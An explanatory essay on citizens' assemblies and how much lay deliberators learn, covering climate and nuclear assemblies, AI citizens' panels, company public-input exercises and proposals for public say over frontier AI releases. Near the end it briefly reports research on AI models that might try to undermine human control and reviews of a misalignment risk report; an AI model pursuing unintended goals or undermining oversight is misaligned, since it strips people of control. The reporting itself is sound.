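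Reading the guide raised the share of confident, correct answers by about ten percentage points among white voters and seven among Hispanic voters. Black and Asian voters also gained slightly less than white voters. Ársælsson and Gastil could not explain the gap by prior knowledge or by faith in deliberation. They raise the possibility that minority voters doubted that a small, mostly white panel had considered their concerns.

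People with less formal education gained as much as people with more, which suggests that people don't have to be well educated to follow such material. But reading one page is much easier than questioning a witness about a technical report. In Climate Assembly UK's first weekend, 93% of members with a degree or similar qualification felt they had influenced the principles the assembly adopted. Among members with the fewest qualifications, 22% neither agreed nor disagreed that they had.

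The assembly's design limited learning too. Organizers split members into three groups, covering travel, the home, and what people buy and eat, because one group could not have studied everything in the time available. One evening, members heard a three-minute summary of what each group had discussed. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues found in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021) that the split reduced learning and made it harder to coordinate the recommendations. Members voted only on their own group's proposals because organizers thought members knew too little about the others. As a result, about 36 people voted on some proposals instead of 108.

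### Does learning change people's minds?

Members of Climate Assembly UK became more confident that Britain could reach net zero. They credited this slightly more to the expert panels than to hearing from one another. But people often don't notice that their opinions have changed, so their explanations for the change may also be unreliable.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at an event with nationally representative participants, and how well each speaker justified it. People tended to change their opinions after another participant engaged with them directly and gave good reasons, and gains in knowledge did not explain the changes.

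Discussion also seems to have mattered in South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* reports that small-group sessions had a particularly strong effect on whether participants switched sides. Televised debates were associated with support for stopping construction, and debates between experts with support for resuming it. If the formats caused this difference, an organizer could influence the result by changing the mix of formats.

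*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear* found that learning more deepened the Korean participants' political divide over the reactors. People on the left and right perceived the risks and the economic case differently, so they could learn the same facts and draw different conclusions.

In the American poll, the parties moved closer together. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly toward doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, while Democrats became more open to new nuclear plants. Participants whose agreement with the factual statements rose more also changed their policy views more, but so did those who became more worried. The surveys measured factual beliefs, worry and policy views at the same times, so they can't show whether new beliefs changed people's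 policy views or the other way around.

Changes of opinion are a poor measure of learning, because a member may learn a great deal and end up with better reasons for the same view. Knobloch and Gastil studied 15 Citizens' Initiative Reviews in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* and found that members who rated the process highly also tended to feel that they had learned. Process quality was less strongly linked to changes of opinion.

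### When a majority is likely to be right

A group can be right more often than its members are. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, considered people voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose each of 101 voters has the same probability *p* of being right, and one voter's mistake makes no other mistake more likely. The chance that at least 51 are right is:

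P = the sum of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

If each of 101 voters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Members of an assembly don't make independent mistakes, because they read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses. Suppose the briefing is sound in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. If each member is right 65% of the time when it is sound and 25% of the time when it is misleading, members are right 55% of the time on average. In a large assembly, the majority is nearly always right when the briefing is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding more members would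 not improve that. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this limit in 2013. The Northwest's nuclear forecasts were not independent either, because Bonneville had prepared many of the utilities' estimates.

Briefings can still help, because people who know nothing about a subject may do no better than chance. The calculation suggests that organizers should spend extra money on a second, independent source of evidence rather than on more members.

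Condorcet's theorem also requires a question with a right answer, such as whether a reactor will open by 2035. No test could check whether households should pay more for electricity so that a coal town can keep its jobs, because the answer depends on how much people value lower bills and those jobs. When 60% of a well-informed assembly says yes, the vote shows what its members prefer after thinking about it, and the theorem gives no reason to think the other 40% are mistaken.

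### Can a diverse group beat experts?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that randomly chosen citizens can learn enough to judge a technical question. *Democratic Reason* (2013) starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which problems a government will face or whose way of thinking will help solve them. Experts tend to have similar training and can get stuck at the same point. Landemore therefore recommends including many people who think differently, and choosing them at random when a whole population can't deliberate together, because random selection preserves much of the population's variety.

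The argument relies on a model that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. The model has 2,000 spots in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 9, and checks the spots at those distances ahead. If one of them has a higher value, the searcher moves there and checks again, and otherwise stops. In a team, the next member continues from where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher value.

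With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible searchers. Hong and Page compared teams of the ten best with teams of ten drawn at random. The random teams reached an average value of about 94.5, and the teams of the best reached about 92.6. The best searchers used similar steps, so when one could not find a higher value, the others usually couldn't either.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough team of randomly chosen searchers will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals from a big enough pool. The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the best solution alone, and that someone in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. It also requires some technical conditions.

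The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. It assumes that any single searcher sometimes gets stuck, but that a team containing every kind of searcher never does. A huge random team contains every kind, while the "best" team ends up as copies of one searcher. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as stated and needed an extra condition, and she argued that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulations. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied that diversity does explain them.

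In the original model, neighboring spots have unrelated values, so skill at one search is little help in another. In 2019 Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues ran a test that matters more for assemblies. They made neighboring spots more alike, which allowed skill to carry over, and teams of the best searchers then did better than teams of randomly chosen searchers. Experience of building one reactor probably helps in building the next, so the revised model may support relying on experts for many engineering questions.

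The model also assumes that everyone can recognize a better answer when someone points it out. That is reasonable for a crossword clue, but not for a safety case or a forecast of demand in 2040. Landemore accepts that members need minimal competence and that the argument applies to questions with better and worse answers. Critics such as the philosopher Jason Brennan respond that the public's errors are systematic, so they add up instead of canceling out. Landemore answers that discussion can expose such errors and that experts also share biases.

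For numerical estimates, Landemore uses another of Page's results, which is always true:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose a power plant will cost $10 billion. If two people guess $8 billion and $14 billion, their average is off by $1 billion. If they instead read the same optimistic briefing and guess $6 billion and $8 billion, their average is off by $3 billion. In both cases one person is off by $2 billion and the other by $4 billion, but the first pair's errors partly cancel because one guess is too low and the other too high. A varied group therefore helps if its members are roughly as accurate as the experts would be, but variety can't make up for guesses that are wildly wrong.

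The energy record partly supports Landemore. Seattle avoided two of the failed nuclear plants after getting a second opinion about electricity demand. But experts wrote that opinion, so the case supports diversity among experts at least as much as diversity among citizens. An assembly can add knowledge that a panel of specialists lacks. One member of Climate Assembly UK valued hearing from people who worked in industry and had different concerns. Such experience is most useful on questions about how a policy would affect people's work or homes.

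### How organizers can steer an assembly

An assembly's organizers can influence its answer through the choice of question and topics, even if nobody lies to its members. Parliament asked Climate Assembly UK how to reach net zero, so whether to aim for it wasn't open for discussion. The committees also listed topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and emissions from making imported goods. When members asked why freight was missing, organizers often blamed the lack of time.

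Members managed to add two topics, including recovery from COVID-19. Elstub and colleagues propose that the government set a broad subject and that members choose the specific questions after some initial learning. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chooses the topics for new assemblies. But when citizens have a freer choice of topic, officials may have no interest in acting on the answer.

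Organizers also have influence through the choice of witnesses. An advisory panel that included business groups helped choose the witnesses for Climate Assembly UK. More than 65% of the assembly's members thought the information was fair and balanced, and 16 of the 20 witnesses who answered a survey agreed. But one witness complained of "being somewhat directed to present a particular view" that the witness didn't hold. Another described a company's presentation as a sales pitch that glossed over the problems with its preferred solution. In France's climate convention and in Ireland, members have had a say in choosing experts. This gives organizers less control, though people new to a subject may not know which experts are missing.

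In South Korea, the committee in charge of the reactor poll wrote two chapters of the briefing book and had each side of the dispute write one. It reversed the order of the opposing chapters in half the copies so that neither side always came first. Nuclear experts checked all the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments, according to Participedia. A chapter with correct figures could therefore still contain a misleading argument. *Public Deliberation on South Korean Nuclear Power Plants* argues that the process both empowered and disempowered lay people's knowledge.

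Whoever drafts the options may have the most power, since members usually vote on the options they are given. The experts leading Climate Assembly UK's sessions on consumption wrote three possible futures, which put different weight on efficiency, on repairing and sharing, and on using less. Some members were unhappy that the options hadn't come from them. One member, who couldn't see how the previous weekend's discussion had led to the options, refused to vote. In another vote, members put stickers on a wall chart, so those who went later could see what was already popular.

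Steering members doesn't always work. Some members felt pushed toward carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, but the assembly remained reluctant to support it. South Australia's jury was asked about the conditions for accepting the nuclear waste plan, but rejected the plan outright.

AI tools could make members less dependent on a few speakers by explaining technical documents in plain language during a session. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that if a tool adapts the background material to each person, members may work from different sets of facts. Private companies would also decide how to frame the trade-offs and which information counts as relevant. This would be a particular problem for an assembly judging the company that made the tool.

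### Values, forecasts and hidden faults

Assemblies seem well suited to ranking principles, judging fairness and deciding which costs and risks people should accept. Nobody can mark such answers right or wrong, but researchers can check whether they are useful and whether they last. A parliamentary official told Elstub and colleagues that it was "very useful to get a clear steer" on the importance of fairness. Texas customers still accepted the cost of a wind farm more than a year after their deliberative poll.

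Lay groups are less likely to come up with new technical solutions. Elstub and colleagues cite earlier research that found assemblies are better at reviewing options than at inventing them, and one official complained that none of Climate Assembly UK's recommendations was groundbreaking.

The assembly also had trouble with questions that required adding up the effects of many policies. One civil servant thought members had rejected carbon capture because they didn't realize that Britain would still need it even if the government adopted every policy they had voted for. But members may have understood this and distrusted the technology. Still, each member had studied only one of the three main topics in depth, so few could have checked the policies' combined effect.

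Forecasting is probably a poor task for an assembly, although none of these studies compared an assembly's forecasts with what later happened. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, some lay volunteers became very good at predicting world events. But they made many predictions, saw the results, and stood out among thousands of participants for their accuracy. An assembly meets for a few weekends on one subject and disbands before anyone knows whether its forecasts were right.

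An assembly is also poorly equipped to find a hidden fault. Diagnosing one can take months of access to documents and staff, and the power to demand what a company hasn't offered. Even South Carolina's utility commissioners, who had a technical agency to help them, didn't see the critical report on the reactors. Assembly members can ask a company whether any outside reviewer has disagreed with its schedule, but they may have no way to check the answer.

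Many decisions combine a forecast with a judgment about values. Assembly members can't say whether a 1% chance of a serious accident is acceptable if the true figure might be 10%. Organizers can instead ask members what they would decide at each level of risk, and leave the estimate to experts who debate their disagreements in front of the assembly.

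## What has come of asking citizens about AI?

No public deliberation on AI has so far decided whether to release a frontier AI model. Governments and universities have asked randomly chosen citizens about AI policy in general or about AI in public services, and AI companies have asked people how a chatbot should behave. Officials and companies have usually welcomed the answers, but it is hard to find decisions that the answers changed.

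### Belgium and French-speaking Switzerland

Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, during its six months chairing the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Sixty people met in Brussels for three weekends. Organizers had invited 16,200 people, and 1,170 volunteered, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The government asked members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European leaders should focus on over the next five years. It wanted a broad vision rather than recommendations, partly because technical details could soon be out of date.

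The panel agreed on nine messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and climate policy to account for AI's energy and water use. They also objected that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as a low risk. But EU negotiators had settled the Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. A statement carried by Press Club acknowledged that EU policy did not sufficiently address members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. The organizers passed the conclusions on to the EU, and Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* said these would help inform the European Commission's AI strategy. That purpose was too general for anyone to check later whether the Commission had followed the conclusions.

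In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends and wrote 20 proposals on issues they chose themselves, from work to cybercrime. The proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for work made by humans, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva. No government had commissioned the assembly, so no official had a duty to answer it. Its final report mentions no official response and leaves open how the proposals might enter politics.

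One of the 20 proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, and it names EPFL as a possible recipient. An EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture on AI and spoke again the next day. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there are good reasons to fund public research. But if a power company had organized an energy assembly, supplied the main lecturer and then received a recommendation for more money, critics would have suspected the company of steering the result.

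### Two assemblies on public services in 2026

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents how its government should use AI, if at all. Officials make deployment decisions like this one, and the county council has the power to act on the answer. Two news organizations had reported that city employees in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. A council member who read the reports sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly.

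KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the county's assembly had 29 members, who met for three weekends and received $500 each. The National Civic League, the organization behind the assembly, gives the number as 40 in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Neither source explains the difference, but if 40 people started and 29 finished, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members.

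Thirty-five recommendations got the 80% support they needed to pass. Members wanted people to make all final decisions, and county employees to disclose when they use AI to answer an email. They also called for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and plan their audits. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

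Some members found the scope too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said the facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental impact of data centers and steered people back to the topic. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. The facilitators had some reason to focus on what the county controls, since the council could act on that directly.

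The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026). Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* expected the council to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Members presented their report on July 8, and the council recognized it, according to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an invitation to a November 2 public discussion with two council members, described the assembly's vote but did not mention the council adopting any recommendations.

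At about the same time, the parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held a larger assembly, asking 78 people how AI and other digital technology could help people live independently in old age, even when they are ill or need care. They met on eight days between April and June 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) reported that they proposed a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care and submit applications, as long as people could also turn to someone local, such as a neighborhood nurse. They also wanted nursing homes to use robots widely to relieve their staff. The whole parliament was due to debate the proposals and then send them to a committee. This guarantees the proposals a public discussion, which the Belgian and Swiss assemblies didn't have, but parliament can still reject them all.

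Other exercises include a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, which reached many conclusions similar to those of the Belgian panel, according to Davies (2024) in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*. More may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, although this was only one of 85 recommendations in its report. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report calling on the British government to set up a permanent assembly. That proposal came from a one-day event for 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public. They were not a random sample, so their support for an assembly is not evidence of what the public wants.

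### What the companies asked

Anthropic's experiment came closest to changing a model. The company trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules.

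Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own constitution. The effect on the product was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, which encouraged respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which a small internal team wrote with help from the model and some outside experts. Landemore objects that the people who use Claude had no part in writing it. In 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 users what they hoped for from AI, but it didn't ask them to decide anything.

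Meta's Community Forums involved more discussion. In 2022, almost 6,500 people from 32 countries talked in small online groups about bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep data. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Like deliberative polls, the forums gathered participants' considered opinions.

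Landemore describes the generative AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. Rose (2026), a former Meta employee who helped build the program, is more favorable, writing in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that it has grown into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. Neither names a product that Meta changed because of a forum.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program of 2023 funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to each build a prototype for gathering the public's views on the use of AI. The grants were for developing methods, so they didn't commit OpenAI to act on any particular answer. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support, and has urged Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to finish it.

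### Who set the question, and who decided?

Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, propose a scale for how much power an organization hands over. Two of the eight authors worked at Meta. The scale has six levels:

- **Level 0:** The company or other authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The public's answer informs the decision, but the authority chooses the question and when to ask it.
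- **Level 2:** The answer takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules it set beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The authority can't veto the answer, as long as it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** The authority also has to ask the public whenever a certain condition is met, for example when it is about to deploy a new model.
- **Level 5:** A democratic system with checks and balances also controls when and how to ask.

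Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's experiment as arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1, and a few features of it as closer to Level 2. By the same definitions, Snohomish County's assembly was also at Level 1:

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Snohomish County, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Anthropic and its partner | The organizers, with the council's support |
| What the public did | Voted on rules and added new ones | Wrote recommendations and voted on them |
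| Who decided what to use | Anthropic | The county council |
| Was the result binding? | No | No, but the council agreed to respond |

The public assembly therefore had no more formal power than the company's exercise. The important difference, which the scale does not measure, is that Snohomish County's voters can remove council members who ignore the recommendations. Claude's users can only switch to another chatbot. South Korea's reactor poll was close to Level 3 because President Moon had promised to accept the result, though no law required him to.

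Meta has given up more power over content moderation than it has over AI. Its Oversight Board, an independent body led by experts, can overrule the company on whether particular posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues rate these rulings Level 4 for the power Meta has handed over, within a very small area, but below Level 1 for how well the board represents the public. The Community Forum on AI was above Level 1 for representation. Meta has thus given binding power to a board led by experts, but has only asked a more representative group for its opinion.

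The release of a new model appears in the framework only as a hypothetical example of a decision that a company might place at Level 2. At that level, the public's "no" would stand unless the company used its veto.

### What participants were taught

The organizers disagreed about whether citizens need to know how AI works. In Belgium they deliberately left that out because they saw such a panel's expertise as "social and human, not technological". They also feared that an opening lecture would limit what members thought to discuss. Members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as medicine, defense and the media, and then asked experts their own questions. In Switzerland, members began with a lecture on how AI works, its history, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Snohomish County's members also had an introduction to the technology. Some of them arrived without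 knowing what a large language model was, while others worked in AI.

Demonstrations can limit a discussion as much as a lecture can. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all three weekends in Belgium and found that the experts at the first one mostly presented AI's potential positively, with exceptions such as deepfakes. Microsoft employees were among the speakers and experts consulted, and one sat on the seven-member committee that oversaw the process.

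The final reports from Belgium and Switzerland describe how members' attitudes changed but include no test of what members learned. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel's report cites a forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear and warns of higher unemployment. Swiss members also became more favorable toward AI. Without a test, nobody can tell how much of either change came from understanding. The Belgian members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the demonstrations may have won them over.

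A lack of information clearly limited the Belgian panel on one subject, the power of a few large AI companies. Members admitted that their view wasn't fully developed and asked for a separate panel on the subject. One member thought they didn't yet know enough to include it at all. This is a serious gap, because who controls AI matters a great deal to any decision about releasing it. The panel wanted governments to have independent advisers with as much expertise as the industry, and elected officials to make the final decisions.

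Members of a related EU panel didn't get answers in time. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens about virtual worlds, computer-generated places where people meet as digital characters. Petit and Oleart report that members started work on the ideas behind their recommendations before experts had answered their first written questions. The answers came at the end of the opening weekend, alongside comic ones from an improvisational theater group. In the final working session, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse, another name for such worlds.

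Assembly members without technical training can ask good questions. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the Snohomish assembly, said its questions were more fundamental than the ones he usually hears from people who buy technology for governments. Members asked what would happen to their data if another company bought the supplier, and whether they would know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. A speaker's praise for the audience is weak evidence, but an auditor would ask the same questions.

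Setting a technical standard was harder. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. Neither number suits every system. A translation tool that gets one sentence in ten slightly wrong may still be useful, but a tool that misclassifies one emergency call in ten could lead to deaths. Members could have said which mistakes they considered unacceptable and left engineers to measure how often each system makes them.

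### Leaving out people who know little about AI

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext has criticized AI companies for "filtering out people without AI knowledge" from their public input exercises, the opposite of Belgium's approach. This was one of several ways Chwalisz said the exercises fall short of democratic standards, in a speech summarized in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. The summary doesn't say which company did this.

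Such a filter excludes people whom AI can affect without their choosing it, such as a patient whose hospital uses it or the victim of an AI-assisted scam. The people who remain may like AI more than the public does. Someone who has never used a chatbot may struggle to suggest rules for one, but it would be fairer to admit everyone and teach them, as the Swiss and Snohomish organizers did.

Self-selection also affects who takes part. The Swiss organizers wrote to 7,000 people, and only 177 volunteered. The organizers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some people from answering the survey that came with the invitation, because they didn't feel familiar enough with AI. Of the 734 who did answer, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. The final draw lowered the share to 37.5% but didn't balance the group for familiarity with AI.

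Google DeepMind researchers have tested a way for people without training to take part in technical discussions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents. The researchers asked 746 people to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to represent them, and by giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked having a representative better than leaving the decision to one system.

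The agents could also bring back the inequality they are meant to remove. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person had told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Someone who knows how to instruct an AI agent would therefore have more influence than someone who doesn't. Agents that ran on a Claude model also had more influence than those that ran on other companies' models.

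### Are the companies looking for advice or approval?

Chwalisz asked whether public-input exercises run by AI companies can ever amount to real oversight of those companies, or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". The companies choose the questions, often leave out the most important ones, and don't have to follow the answers. A company can then tell regulators and customers that it consulted the public without risking anything. Chwalisz still considers the experiments useful building blocks.

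Petit and Oleart similarly accuse governments of "citizenwashing". They argue that the Belgian and virtual worlds panels took the development of the technology for granted and mainly built support for policies that suited large technology companies. The Belgian panel's calls for more investment in European AI fit this account. The organizers may have influenced the discussion, but they didn't get a simple endorsement, because members also described monopolies as a danger to democracy, suggested taxing profits from AI, and disagreed with the AI Act on deepfakes.

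The organisers of the company exercises reply that without them, companies would decide alone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how their models behave. Five of its seven authors worked at Anthropic. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, adds that written principles let the public steer a model directly and understand the rules it follows, which is harder with other training methods.

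Rose argues that consultation also serves the companies, because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk. In this view, the public should set values and priorities, and experts should work out how to act on them. Rose concedes that organizations treated many early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them away from their main decisions, which supports part of Chwalisz's criticism. Rose's hope that consultation will boost AI adoption also supports it, because a company that wants more customers has a reason to ask how its product should behave but much less reason to ask whether to release it.

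A company can have both motives at once, so arguing about its sincerity won't settle much. A more useful test is whether it has ever accepted an answer it didn't want. Moon accepted one when he let construction of the South Korean reactors continue. Among the company exercises, Anthropic's experiment comes closest because it at least trained a model on the public's rules, but there is no sign that the one principle added to Claude 3 required the company to give anything up.

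Even a constitution written entirely by the public would leave most deployment decisions to the company, because it governs how a model behaves, not who may use it. In its dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that those limits came from Anthropic's contract, and the company acknowledged that its constitution doesn't govern military deployments.

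## How would an elected board and an assembly decide on releasing a frontier AI model?

Nobody has yet put the release of a frontier AI model to an elected board or a citizens' assembly. Several people have proposed ways to give the public a say, but they disagree about who counts as the public and how much it should decide.

### One global assembly or many local ones?

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a worldwide consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before. First, the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which each reach roughly a billion people a month, would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution that kept regional disagreements visible. People would then debate the draft in online discussions facilitated by AI. Finally, local and national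 assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

Landemore concedes several weaknesses. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and the models that summarize their answers are biased. When The Economist compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries, the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The companies would also run the first stage of a process whose result is supposed to apply to them. Landemore accepts this because no government can reach so many people so quickly, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly. No court could enforce the constitution, which would work through reputation, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so somebody would still have to decide whether a model complied.

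A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compared the race between AI companies to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone.

Suppose that each of six companies gains 10 if all six slow down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while another company races. A company does better by slowing down only if the chance that all five rivals will slow down is above 40%. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is about 33%, so the company races. At 90% each, the chance is about 59%, so it slows down. The company changes its decision because it trusts its rivals more, even though its gains from each outcome are the same.

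Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies bring them in and set the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

The argument depends on what each side expects to gain. If a company expects to gain more by racing while the others slow down than by joining them, it will race even if it trusts them completely, and a witness who confirms their slowdown can't change that. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects AI to bring lasting military superiority may disagree. Assembly members also can't inspect a data center themselves, so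 a rival would still have to trust the evaluators who brief them.

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would rather spend the money on local and regional assemblies than on a global one. They point out that no global authority could enforce its conclusions. A global assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, and they struggled to identify any concrete effect. Local people know the hospitals and schools where an AI system will run, and a local government can act on their recommendations. Verhulst and Chwalisz also want assemblies on EU policy, since the EU makes much of the new law on AI.

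Their argument is strongest for AI in public services, like the systems Snohomish County's assembly considered. A county can decide whether its employees use a chatbot, but it can't stop a company from releasing one to the rest of the world.

Another option is to give citizens power through government purchasing. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* outlines a People's AI Constitution Council, a group chosen by lot that would select a small set of constitutions for AI models. Only developers that adopted one of them could win federal contracts. This would give the public's choice some force without a new regulator. But a company could give up the contracts, and a constitution doesn't settle whether to release a model. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further, calling for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals and limits.

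### The case for experts

Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told Congress in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Marcus also wanted scientists to test new systems before release, according to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). The case for this approach is that a model's ability to help an attacker, like a drug's toxicity, is a matter of fact that specialists can test and a vote can't change.

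But AI evaluators have no equivalent of a drug trial. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies' claims about this risk are usually too imprecise to verify or disprove. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the tools to pace frontier development deliberately. When experts are this unsure, somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Citizens have a good claim to make that decision, though they can't reduce the uncertainty themselves.

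Experts also need to be independent of the companies they check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and will fund the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which will coordinate testing before release. They say they modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the SEC, oversees it, and SAFA has no such overseer. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll shows strong support for independence, but it doesn't show whether people want experts or citizens to set the standards.

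Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Utility regulation has a similar problem, since the people who know the industry best have often worked in it.

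### What METR learned from the private evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much an outside reviewer's judgment can depend on evidence the public never sees. Anthropic published one version of the report and gave METR a fuller one.

The first review covered misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from it was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

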